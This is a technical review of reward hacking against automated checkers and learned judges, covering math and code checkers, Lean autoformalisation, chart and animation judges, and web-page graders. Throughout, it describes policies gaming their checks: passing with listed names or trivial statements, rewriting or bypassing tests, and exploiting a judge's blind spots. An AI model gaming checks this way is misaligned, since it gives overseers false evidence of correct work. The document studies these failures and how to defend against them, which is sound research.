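In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Jaideep Ray tested checkers by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many deliberately awkward inputs to find where it fails. Ray wrote a faulty and a strict version of each of three checkers, one for final answers in mathematics, one for short Python functions, and one for tool calls, which are structured messages (here in JSON) that a model uses to request an action from another program.

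The bugs were ordinary. The faulty mathematics checker accepted a response if the first number in it was correct, even if the final answer was wrong. The tool-call checker confirmed that the required fields were present but not that their values were correct, so a meeting on the wrong day would pass. The code checker ran only the visible tests and accepted programs that printed the expected text instead of returning the right value.

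Over ten rounds of fuzzing, the faulty versions accepted 83.2% of wrong mathematics answers, 86.9% of wrong tool calls and 55.7% of wrong programs. The strict versions accepted none, but Ray had built them to catch the same kinds of mistake that he generated, so this result is little evidence that they would catch other kinds.

Ray then simulated training with a simple learner that chose among ready-made responses and picked the rewarded ones more often. With the faulty mathematics checker, the average reward reached 0.972, but only 16.9% of responses were correct. With the strict checker, the average reward was 0.906 and 90.6% of responses were correct. In a separate test, a search guided only by the rewards found an exploit of the faulty mathematics checker within two tries in 94 of 100 trials. Ray trained no neural network, and the exploits were already among the responses he supplied.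 The results therefore show how quickly reward feedback leads to an exploit once a policy can produce it, but not how often a real policy would produce one.

Ray also repaired the faulty checkers one step at a time. Each row of this table adds a fix to the ones above it.

| Checker | Fix added | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | None | 100 of 120 |
| | Require a marked final answer | 28 |
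| | Reject contradictory answers | 28 |
| | Compare numbers more strictly | 0 |
| Tool calls | None | 437 of 500 |
| | Check the tool's name | 374 |
| | Check the values | 187 |
| | Reject extra fields | 124 |
| | Reject duplicate fields | 62 |
| | Accept only a complete JSON object | 0 |
| Python functions | None | 55 of 100 |
| | Check returned values, ignore printed text | 26 |
| | Add hidden tests | 0 |

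The contradiction check made no difference, probably because the required marker had already caught those cases. Without the step-by-step counts, a developer might have credited the check with part of the improvement.

Existing software gave a less clear result. Math-verify, an open-source answer checker, accepted 10 of 60 wrong responses. All ten mentioned the right value in a sentence but not in the required form, so accepting them is a bug only if the form matters. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60, but it could read only 76% of all the responses, compared with 90% for math-verify. Neither rejected a correct answer in this small test, although answer-matching rules often do so in practice. A third program, jsonschema, rejected all 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it could not parse any of them, so a perfect record can mean that the checker never examined the content.

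### A correct test that covers too little

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied a checker that had no bug in this sense. They gave models descriptions of trains, each labelled eastbound or westbound, and asked for a logical rule that explained the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The checker applied the rule to the trains and compared the results with the labels. A model could pass by listing the eastbound trains by name, without explaining the labels.

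A second checker ran the same answer on a copy of the problem in which every train and car had a new name but kept its colour and other properties. A real rule still works on the copy, while a list of the original names fails.

Helff and colleagues trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B, an open language model, for about 500 steps each, changing only which checker gave the reward. In the run rewarded by the first checker, the two checkers' scores rose together until about step 250. The first checker's score then kept climbing while the renaming checker's levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of a possible 10. In the run rewarded by the renaming checker, the gap stayed near zero. There was only one run of each kind, but the difference was large, and its cause is easy to see in the outputs.

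Renaming only blocks shortcuts that depend on names. A model could still write a long rule that describes each eastbound train's exact combination of colours and lengths, and that rule would pass both checks.

Helff and colleagues also claim that such shortcuts are specific to models trained with verifiable rewards, but their evidence for this is weaker. GPT-5 nano used shortcuts on 368 of 1,000 problems and GPT-5 on 4, while GPT-4o used none, but outsiders can only presume how OpenAI trained these models. Of three Olmo models known to have had such training, two used no shortcuts and the third, which had trained for longer, used 13. GPT-5 mini's count rose from zero at low reasoning effort to more than 80 at high effort.

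Small test suites don't always do this much damage. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 250 short Python problems. Some runs used the original tests, about three per problem, and others used about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. In the main model's runs, the original tests rewarded 2,821 programs that failed the larger suite. An audit found that about 48% of these were actually wrong, and the rest failed because of the tests themselves. After 400 steps, however, the two sets of runs differed by only 0.20 percentage points on new problems, with a statistical upper bound of 0.75 points.

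The most likely explanation is that these errors had little in common. Listing names works on every train problem, but a wrong program usually passes only the weak tests for its own problem, so there is no general habit for training to reinforce. Li and colleagues saw the same contrast in multiplication, where a planted wrong answer did more harm when every problem shared it. Zhang also found that the model wrote the same kinds of wrong program before training, and that their share did not grow during training. Results might differ with larger models or longer runs.

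### Lean statements that compile but misstate the problem

Lean is a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. If a person fixes the statement of a theorem and a model supplies the proof, Lean's acceptance is strong evidence that the proof is right. In autoformalisation, the model writes the statement itself by translating a problem from ordinary language into Lean. Lean can then check only that the statement is well formed, meaning that every term is defined and every operation applies to the right type of object.

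Suppose the problem is to prove that (a − b) + b = a. The statement is true if the translation makes a and b integers, but false if it makes them natural numbers, because Lean then treats 2 − 3 as 0, and (2 − 3) + 3 gives 3 instead of 2. Lean accepts both translations, and would accept a statement on a different subject, because the translation has a placeholder instead of a proof and Lean checks only that the statement is well formed.

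In *FormaRL*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a policy trains on Lean's check alone. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 859 problems without reference translations. Their full reward is 1 if Lean accepts the statement and a learned judge, DeepSeek-V3, rates it as matching the problem, and 0 otherwise. They also trained the model on each half of the reward separately. In this table, another language model judges whether the statements match the problems.

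| Reward | Compiles | Matches the problem | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean check only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Judge only | 0.27% | 74.66% | 0% |
| Lean check and judge | 35.58% | 57.14% | 26.15% |

(The last figure comes from a separate table, for what appears to be the same model.)

With the Lean check alone, the policy learned to write the same trivial statement for every problem. This is the same kind of exploit as the plain cube in the earlier example, but it occurred in a real training run. With the judge alone, the policy copied the problem's ordinary wording into its answer, which preserved the meaning but was not Lean code. The policy improved only when an output had to satisfy both graders, because each rejected the outputs that exploited the other.

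The trained model could still have exploited the judge in some subtler way, so the researchers reviewed 100 outputs by hand. People accepted 38.8% of the trained model's compiling statements, and the evaluating model accepted 50.4%. For an existing translator that had not trained on this reward, the figures were 25.0% and 37.4%. The evaluating model's acceptance rate was too high by about 12 points in both cases, so there is no sign that training widened the gap.

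That leniency matters more if a developer samples many translations and keeps any that the judge accepts. On undergraduate problems, the judge rejected 79.68% of deliberately altered statements. If its errors were independent, it would reject every one of eight wrong statements only about 16% of the time (0.7968⁸).

### How often compiling statements are wrong

Researchers often report only the share of statements that compile. *Sage* (2026) criticises this practice because many such statements are empty or unfaithful. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) built a GPT-5.2 agent that could search Lean's library and revise its work after compiler errors, and tested it on 227 university-level statements. The agent produced a compiling version of 87.2% of them, but only 57.7% also got at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness from both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

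Three people reviewed all 67 compiling statements that the judges had rejected. They confirmed 54 as errors and found the other 13 faithful. So at least 54 of the 198 compiling statements, more than a quarter, misstated the problem. The agent did not train on the compiler's feedback, but the feedback had a similar effect, because an agent that repairs a statement until Lean accepts it can change the theorem's meaning. The feedback accounted for most of the gain in compiling statements, and nearly half of that gain failed the check for faithfulness.

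The judges' acceptances were much more reliable than their rejections. On a separate sample from another system, people agreed with 44 of the judges' 46 acceptances, but with only 4 of their 7 rejections of statements that compiled. False rejections became more important as translators improved. When GPT-5.2 graded translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, it accepted 83% from each, and a later review found that only 4 of the 54 translations it rejected were wrong. The reviewers were two language models, including Opus 5.5, so the count of real errors may be too low. But the result fits the earlier finding that answer-matching rules reject more correct answers from stronger models.

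If a correct translation already exists, Lean can help check whether a new statement has the same meaning. Software can try to prove that each statement implies the other, which allows for differences in wording that a direct comparison would penalise. Zhang and colleagues tried this on 183 pairs of statements that their judges had accepted and proved 113 pairs equivalent. The search found no proof for the other 70, which may or may not have been equivalent. As a reward, the method would seldom accept a wrong statement but would reject many good ones.

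Another approach needs no reference but depends on learned models. *Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning* (2026) describes a reward that translates the Lean statement back into ordinary language and compares the result with the original problem. In some cases, the back-translator repeated the original wording, so the reward was perfect however bad the Lean was. The paper recommends adding the compiler's verdict. *SFT-GRPO Data Overlap as a Post-Training Hyperparameter for Autoformalization* (2026) does this by giving a learned judge's score as the reward only to statements that compile.

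Specifications for ordinary programs have the same weakness. In formal verification, software proves that a program satisfies a written specification, which is a much stronger guarantee than passing a few tests. But *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a specification that required only a non-negative result. The policy earned the full reward by returning a constant, because the proof was valid even though the program did not do the task.

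### When the policy can reach the checker

Of the outputs discussed here, code is the most open to exploitation, because a checker has to run the policy's program to test it. Helff and colleagues list earlier cases in which models overwrote tests, replaced scoring functions, deleted assertions or ended a program early to get a pass. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues class this as exploitation of the environment, a category that also includes tampering with logs and, for robots, with what a camera can see. The viewBox exploit in SVG drawings also fits this category.

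In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that used language models to write GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on a graphics processor. The system generated many candidates and selected fast ones that passed a correctness test, and the company reported speeds 10 to 100 times those of standard software. Outside users soon found that some kernels did not work as claimed. Sakana AI then corrected its claim and acknowledged that the system had found a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. A grader can therefore be exploited during a search among candidates, as well as during training.

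The affected kernels bypassed the comparison itself, so more test cases would not have fixed the problem. The remedy is to isolate the output by running it where it cannot read or change the tests, the expected results or the timer, and to accept only the values it returns. This is hard to do securely, and Ray warns that his code checker is not safe for untrusted code even though it uses a separate process with restricted functions and a time limit.

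Helff and colleagues cite earlier reports of reward hacking, including one from June 2025 on recent leading models by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that models that learn to hack coding tasks can become misaligned much more broadly.

### What developers can establish about a checker

The strongest argument for checkers is that people can find and fix these failures. A developer can read the checker's code, fuzz it, repair a fault and rerun the checker on every stored output to see which rewards would have changed. The strict mathematics checker and the renaming test for trains are both repairs of this kind.

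Developers can look for weak tests before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the starting model and counted those that passed the weak tests but failed the stronger ones. Problems with higher counts tended to be those where such programs were rewarded more often during training (a rank correlation of 0.80). The counts identified the weak tests but did not predict harm, which turned out to be small. The method also needs a stronger checker, and a developer who has one may prefer to train on it unless it is too slow.

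If a checker consists of a few explicit rules, a developer can prove things about it. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) describes a rule-based labeller for pairs of answers to sensitive requests. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B, first records the topic of the request and nine yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the user wants step-by-step instructions and whether the answer is a refusal. Eight rules then turn these attributes into a verdict on each answer, and a fixed ranking of verdicts decides which answer is better.

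With ten topics and nine attributes, there are 10 × 2⁹ = 5,120 possible combinations. A solver (a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions) examined all 25 pairs of rules with different verdicts and showed that no combination can trigger both rules in a pair. Lyu and Rahmani also listed the 476 combinations that no rule covers, 384 of which concern topics outside the labeller's categories. In most of the rest, the topic is sensitive and the user neither asks for a method nor gives a purpose such as research or fiction. The labeller gives no verdict in these cases, so the gap cannot become a training label unnoticed.

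None of this shows that the labels are right. In the cases that could be scored, Llama agreed with a panel of six people only 76% of the time on whether a prompt asked for step-by-step instructions. Nearly all its errors on this attribute could cause a harmless question to be labelled as a request for a method. All eight of its unusable outputs came from harmful prompts about self-harm. The rules are also coarse, because they treat any substantive answer to a request for a method on a sensitive topic as harmful, even if it offers a safe alternative.

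### Whether the same is possible for a learned judge

Developers can also fuzz a learned judge, as in the mathematics tests that used empty answers. They can store its verdicts and rerun it if they keep a copy of the model. But repeatable verdicts can still be biased. Lyu and Rahmani cite work by Norman and colleagues in which two judges gave highly consistent verdicts on repeated runs but strongly favoured answers in a particular position.

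Repairing a model judge is less certain than repairing a program. Ray could add a rule against duplicate fields and know exactly which additional tool calls it would reject. Fine-tuning a judge on its mistakes also changes its verdicts on other outputs, and nobody can tell how from the model's parameters. In the earlier mathematics experiments, fine-tuning stopped the known exploits, but a new search found others.

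A judge gives some verdict on almost any input, so no one can list the inputs it leaves uncovered. The closest substitute is a measured error rate, such as the one from the Lean study, where 44 of 46 acceptances were correct. That rate was measured on translations from one system, and a policy trained against the same judges might produce very different translations.

One partial answer, suggested by the rule-based labeller, is to give the learned model narrow questions and leave the final decision to rules. Lyu and Rahmani compared this with asking the same Llama model directly for a verdict, and the two methods disagreed on 93 of 443 pairs. A policy trained on the rule-based labels refused 40.5% of harmless prompts that resembled unsafe ones, compared with 45.6% for a policy trained on the direct verdicts. Both refused about 85% of toxic prompts. The rule-based labeller had selected the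 pairs, so the comparison was uneven, but the rules did not obviously make the labels worse.

A developer could split up the judging of CAD parts in the same way. A VLM would answer separately whether the part has a hole, whether the hole goes all the way through and whether it is in the centre, and fixed rules would combine the answers. A solver could confirm that the rules give exactly one verdict for every combination of answers. The developer would still have to test the VLM on rendered parts to measure how often it reports a hole that isn't there, and repeat the tests as the policy changes.

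## Charts, web pages and animations: combining a validity check with a learned judge

Some research groups think the way to fix a weak judge is to use a better one after a validity check. They first run the policy's code, giving little or no reward if the output fails to render, and then have a VLM grade the rendered result. This approach suits charts, web pages and animations because a working program can easily draw the wrong thing, and the size of the error is hard to measure with a fixed rule.

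### Similarity scores that miss errors in charts

In *Visual-ERM*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) train models to turn a picture of a chart, table or drawing back into code. They argue that models can hack the usual rewards for this task. Rewards based on text rules compare the model's code with reference code and ignore the rendered picture. One of them, tree-edit-distance similarity (TEDS), measures how closely two tables match in structure and content. It gave 0.92 out of 1 to a table with wrong numbers and a muddled header hierarchy.

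Vision models such as DINO compare pictures, but they learn to ignore small shifts, which can change the data in a chart. One chart had a DINO similarity above 0.99 despite errors in its colour bar, vertical axis and bubble positions.

When Liu and colleagues trained policies on these rewards, the scores rose quickly and then levelled off, which they interpret as reward hacking. Scores can level off for other reasons, so the results on tables are better evidence. Training on TEDS raised TEDS only from 78.9 to 79.2 on one benchmark, while edit distance worsened from 23.2 to 31.6. Training on DINO similarity lowered TEDS to 62.2. The DINO reward worked well on charts, however, so its usefulness depends on the kind of image.

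### A judge that lists the differences

Visual-ERM is an 8-billion-parameter VLM, fine-tuned from Qwen3-VL, that compares the original picture with the rendered output. It returns a list of differences, each with a type, a description and a severity from 1 to 3. To make about 340,000 training examples, stronger models inserted errors into correct code, and a weaker model attempted the task and made its own mistakes. GPT-5-mini then listed the differences between each pair of pictures.

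The reward for the policy is

r = r_render + (1 − S / S_max)

where r_render is 1 if the code renders and 0 otherwise, S is the sum of the severities, and S_max is the largest sum in the batch. Adding severities makes some odd trades. A chart of the wrong type (severity 3) loses no more than a correct chart with three slightly wrong colours.

The input picture serves as the reference, so nobody has to write correct code for the training prompts. This table shows average benchmark scores before and after training with each reward.

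| Policy and task | Before | DINO reward | Visual-ERM reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, charts | 69.6 | 76.1 | 78.0 |
| VinciCoder-8B, charts | 67.4 | 72.5 | 77.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, tables | 76.8 | 65.3 | 79.5 |
| VinciCoder-8B, SVG | 87.9 | 86.3 | 91.6 |

The main result is an 8.4-point gain for Qwen3-VL-8B on charts, but training with the DINO reward alone produced a gain of 6.5 points. The gain on tables was 2.7 points. For SVG, the paper's abstract reports a gain of 4.1 points, while its results tables show overall gains of 3.7 for VinciCoder and 5.2 for Qwen3-VL-8B. Half of the chart score comes from a GPT model's ratings, so part of the chart gain may reflect preferences the two models share.

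The judge still makes many mistakes. Liu and colleagues tested it on 1,335 pairs of pictures with known differences, and it scored an F1 of 42.1. The same model scored 5.3 before fine-tuning, and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 29.5. A judge that found half of the real differences, and was right about half of those it reported, would score 50. Training may have worked anyway because the mistakes varied from picture to picture, leaving no consistent error for the policy to exploit.

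Visual-ERM added little to the training time. A step took 0.17 hours with this judge, 0.15 with a text rule and 0.24 with DINO, which had to process each picture in patches.

Visual-ERM was almost as useful when the policy was not trained. When the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B revised its code over three rounds using Visual-ERM's list of differences, its chart score rose from 69.6 to 77.6. Using its own criticism instead lowered the score to 65.7.

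### Questions about an animation

When a user asks for a new animation, the judge has no original to compare it with. *Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a list of statements about the scene instead. In one example, a charged particle spirals up the inside of a dome and gradually slows down. The policy reads the description of the scene and writes Python code that saves a video.

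GPT-4o wrote 4 to 12 statements for each scene, such as that the particle follows a spiral path and visibly loses speed. The reward is 1 if the judge confirms every statement, and 0 if it rejects any or the code fails. During training, the verdict on each video is a majority vote of three VLMs (Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and GLM-4.6V), which multiplies the compute needed for judging. A fourth, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, assesses the test videos, so a trick that fools only the training judges should not raise the test score.

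Wang and colleagues also tried a judge that evaluated the code without running it. Its judgments matched people's on 69.1% of 2,136 outputs, compared with 87.8% for the VLM that evaluated the videos. Training took about 296 seconds per step with the code-only judge and 579 seconds when the system rendered and evaluated every video.

A 7-billion-parameter model passed 4.4% of the tests after supervised training and 11.1% after GRPO, while the share of its outputs that were playable videos rose from 30.0% to 81.5%. About 14% of the playable videos passed at either stage, so nearly all of the improvement came from producing more playable videos, which a program could have rewarded without a VLM. The newly playable scenes may have been harder, though, in which case the steady pass rate could hide some improvement in quality.

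Results from the 32-billion-parameter model are better evidence that the judges helped. Wang and colleagues compared responses only where the original, supervised and GRPO versions had all produced a playable video. Of these responses, 24% passed after supervised training and 44% after GRPO, a difference that a check for playable videos could not have produced.

### What 88.7% agreement can rule out

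After GRPO, people agreed with the test judge on 88.7% of the smaller model's outputs, which Wang and colleagues treat as evidence against reward hacking. But a judge that rejected everything would have agreed with people at least 80% of the time, because people passed 15.8% of all outputs, or about 19% of the playable ones.

The published figures also can't all describe the same set of outputs. After supervised training, the judge passed 4.4% of outputs and people passed 6.1%, so the two could disagree on at most 10.5%, but the reported disagreement is 11.8%. Wang and colleagues probably measured agreement only on videos that played, as they did when they first tested the judge. If so, people rejected about a fifth of the videos the judge accepted, both before and after GRPO. That share should have grown if the policy had been learning to fool the test judge.

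The pass rate given by people rose from 6.1% to 15.8%, which is stronger evidence than their agreement with the test judge. The rise rules out an exploit as complete as the plain cube in the earlier example, but not one that affects only some of the accepted videos or would emerge only with training beyond this run's 150 steps. It also provides little evidence about the three training judges, because the check after GRPO involved only the test judge. The training judges had agreed with people on 83% to 85% of videos, but those videos came from another model.

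A judge that checks a video against ten statements can still pass a bad one by making a single mistake, because the video may violate only one of the statements. Taking a majority vote of three judges reduces this risk, unless they all share the same weakness. If each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly confirming the violated statement, the majority will confirm it only 2.8% of the time.

The error analysis shows one possible weakness of this kind. In 19% of the cases where people and the test judge disagreed, important motion happened outside the frame and the VLM treated it as visible. A policy could exploit this by moving the difficult part of a scene off the screen.

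### Web pages that fail to render

*ReLook* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains small language models to write web pages from a user's request. A browser loads each page and takes three screenshots over about two seconds. Qwen2.5-VL-72B then scores the page from the screenshots, the request and the code. If any required screenshot is invalid, the reward is 0. The training software also multiplies the score by a length factor, which falls from 1 at 12,000 tokens to 0 at 14,000.

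Without the zero rule, a broken page could still get a good score if its code looked sensible, because the judge also reads the code. On a set of 300 tasks, Qwen2.5-7B scored 21.59 out of 100 before training, 24.89 after training on the judge alone, and 25.84 with the zero rule added. Li and colleagues credit the rule with preventing reward hacking. But the test also gives broken pages a zero, so the extra 0.95 points may only mean that more pages rendered.

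On a benchmark that uses unit tests and is therefore independent of the judge, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 65.00% to 63.25% after training on the judge alone, even though its visual score had risen. The full system reached 67.50%. Judge-only training raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 57.50% to 61.75%, so Qwen's drop may be noise.

ReLook also trains the policy to revise a page after reading the judge's comments. At first, Li and colleagues penalised any revision that scored lower than the previous version, and the policy avoided the penalty by revising less often. They replaced the penalty with a rule that keeps a revision only if it scores higher than every earlier version, and allows up to ten attempts. This removed the incentive to revise less, but choosing the highest of several scores also favours pages that the judge overrates.

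Five people compared ReLook with the untrained model on 100 tasks. By majority vote, ReLook was better on 50, equal on 30 and worse on 20. The judge occupied 32 of the 64 GPUs used in training.

### Multiplying by a gate or adding a bonus

ReLook multiplies the judge's score by 1 if the code renders and by 0 if it doesn't, while Visual-ERM adds 1 to the score when the code renders. The invented example below compares the two methods on four web pages. The judge reads the code, so it can score even a page that fails to render.

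| Page | Judge's score | Score × gate | Score + bonus of 0.5 | Score + bonus of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails to render, tidy code | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Renders, poor | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Renders, fair | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Renders, good | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

With a bonus of 0.5, the broken page earns more than the poor page that works, because its high score from the judge outweighs the failure. A policy could then learn to write code that reads well but doesn't run. Both the gate and a bonus at least as large as the range of the judge's scores prevent this, whatever scores the judge gives. Visual-ERM's bonus is large enough, and its judge has no picture to score when the code fails.

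The two designs can still train the policy differently. Suppose the broken page gets 0 under both. GRPO then gives the four pages advantages of about −1.18, −0.59, +0.29 and +1.47 with the gate, and −1.62, +0.07, +0.49 and +1.06 with the bonus of 1. The bonus slightly reinforces the poor page, because the extra point for rendering lifts its score above the group's average. Once every page in a group renders, the bonus raises all the scores equally and doesn't change the advantages. This may be why Visual-ERM's results on tables hardly changed without the bonus (79.0 instead of 79.5).

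A validity check works badly as a gate if the policy's outputs rarely pass it. In the animation experiment, the 7-billion-parameter model produced a playable video only 0.2% of the time before any training, so nearly every group of eight attempts would have scored all zeros. Supervised training therefore came first. Even afterwards, the model passed at least once in eight attempts on only 18.3% of test scenes.

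### Rewarding resemblance to demonstrations

A gate can also control a judge of style. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, propose VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), which uses the reward

R = V × D

where V is 1 if the output passes a checker and 0 otherwise. D comes from a discriminator, a learned judge that estimates the probability that an output is a demonstration and not the policy's work. Like the judge in Adv-GRPO, the discriminator keeps training alongside the policy.

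The first test was fixing bugs in short Python programs, with human fixes as demonstrations and unit tests as the checker. People usually fix these bugs by changing only a few tokens. A policy trained on the unit tests alone often rewrote the whole program, despite instructions not to. VARL raised the share of correct fixes from 50% to 65%, similar to training on the tests alone, and kept the edits close to human size. Training with the discriminator alone kept the edits small but did not improve accuracy.

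Another test used a deliberately flawed checker. The policy had to combine several numbers to reach a target, and it returned two files, a solution and the test for it. The checker ran the solution against that test, so the policy could pass by rewriting the test. Policies trained on the checker alone cheated this way in at least 96% of their outputs, even with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. With VARL, about 1% of outputs cheated, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%.

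The demonstrations for this task came from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, and 10% of them cheated too. An ideal discriminator gives each kind of output the score

D = ρ / (ρ + π)

where ρ is how common that kind is among the demonstrations and π is how common it is among the policy's outputs. Suppose the discriminator notices only whether the test file has changed, and 90% of the policy's passing outputs cheat. A cheating output then gets D = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.1, and an honest one gets 0.9. If honest attempts succeed 20% of the time, they earn 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 on average, compared with 0.1 for cheating.

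Adding the two rewards instead, with the same values of D, would give an honest attempt 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1 on average and cheating 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, so the combined reward would not discourage cheating. Damani and colleagues tested both versions and found that multiplication worked much better in this task, but the choice made little difference in bug fixing.

This defence depends on the demonstrations, because the discriminator would have favoured cheating if most of them had contained it. The discriminator can also rely on superficial features. When Damani and colleagues used the method for short stories, a discriminator that read the full text relied heavily on length, and the policy's stories swung between long and short. Giving the discriminator summaries instead made training more stable.

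### Keyword rules and a VLM judge

Yao and colleagues compared two ways of rewarding a VLM for supporting its answers with evidence from the image. Both built on a reward for matching the reference answer. Qwen3-VL-235B then classified the trained models' outputs as reward hacking or not.

| Task | Grader of visual evidence | Hacking without the evidence reward | Hacking with it |
|---|---|---|---|
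| Safety questions | Keyword program | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| Chart questions | VLM judge | 10.0% | 8.5% |

The policies hacked the keyword program more. They could earn its reward by naming likely objects without connecting them to the image. The table shows results for the 2-billion-parameter model on safety questions. The keyword reward also increased hacking in the three larger models, by 2.2 to 3.4 points.

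The comparison is less controlled than Yao and colleagues suggest, because the two graders worked on different tasks. The VLM that judged evidence during training on charts also counted the hacks afterwards, so it could have missed the same hacks both times. The keyword program's result doesn't have this problem, since that VLM took no part in training on safety questions.

The reward for matching the reference answer also used keywords, but adding it had cut the same small model's hacking rate from 42.6% to 25.5%. A word from the correct answer is fairly good evidence that the model answered correctly, but an object's name is poor evidence that the model looked at the picture.

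### Valid outputs that exploit the judge

Once every output passes the validity gate, the gate multiplies every score by 1, so only the judge's score affects what the policy learns. The SVG systems with validity gates had this problem because an overly simple diagram still renders. In ReLook's screenshots of web pages, a button that does nothing looks the same as one that works, so the judge could detect the fault only from the code.

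Damani and colleagues' experiments with short stories show that a policy can drift far from human writing without producing anything invalid. One policy was trained only to write stories that Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite would prefer to human ones. About 30% of its stories were overwritten, and more than half had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories.

GPT-5.5 judged the finished stories with a different prompt and did not penalise this narrowing. It chose that policy's stories over human ones slightly more often than it chose VARL's over human ones, although VARL's were more varied and closer to human writing. Testing with a separate judge would therefore not have exposed the problem. Damani and colleagues found the narrowing by having GPT-5.5 label the tone, pacing and other features of 200 stories and comparing the counts with those for human stories.
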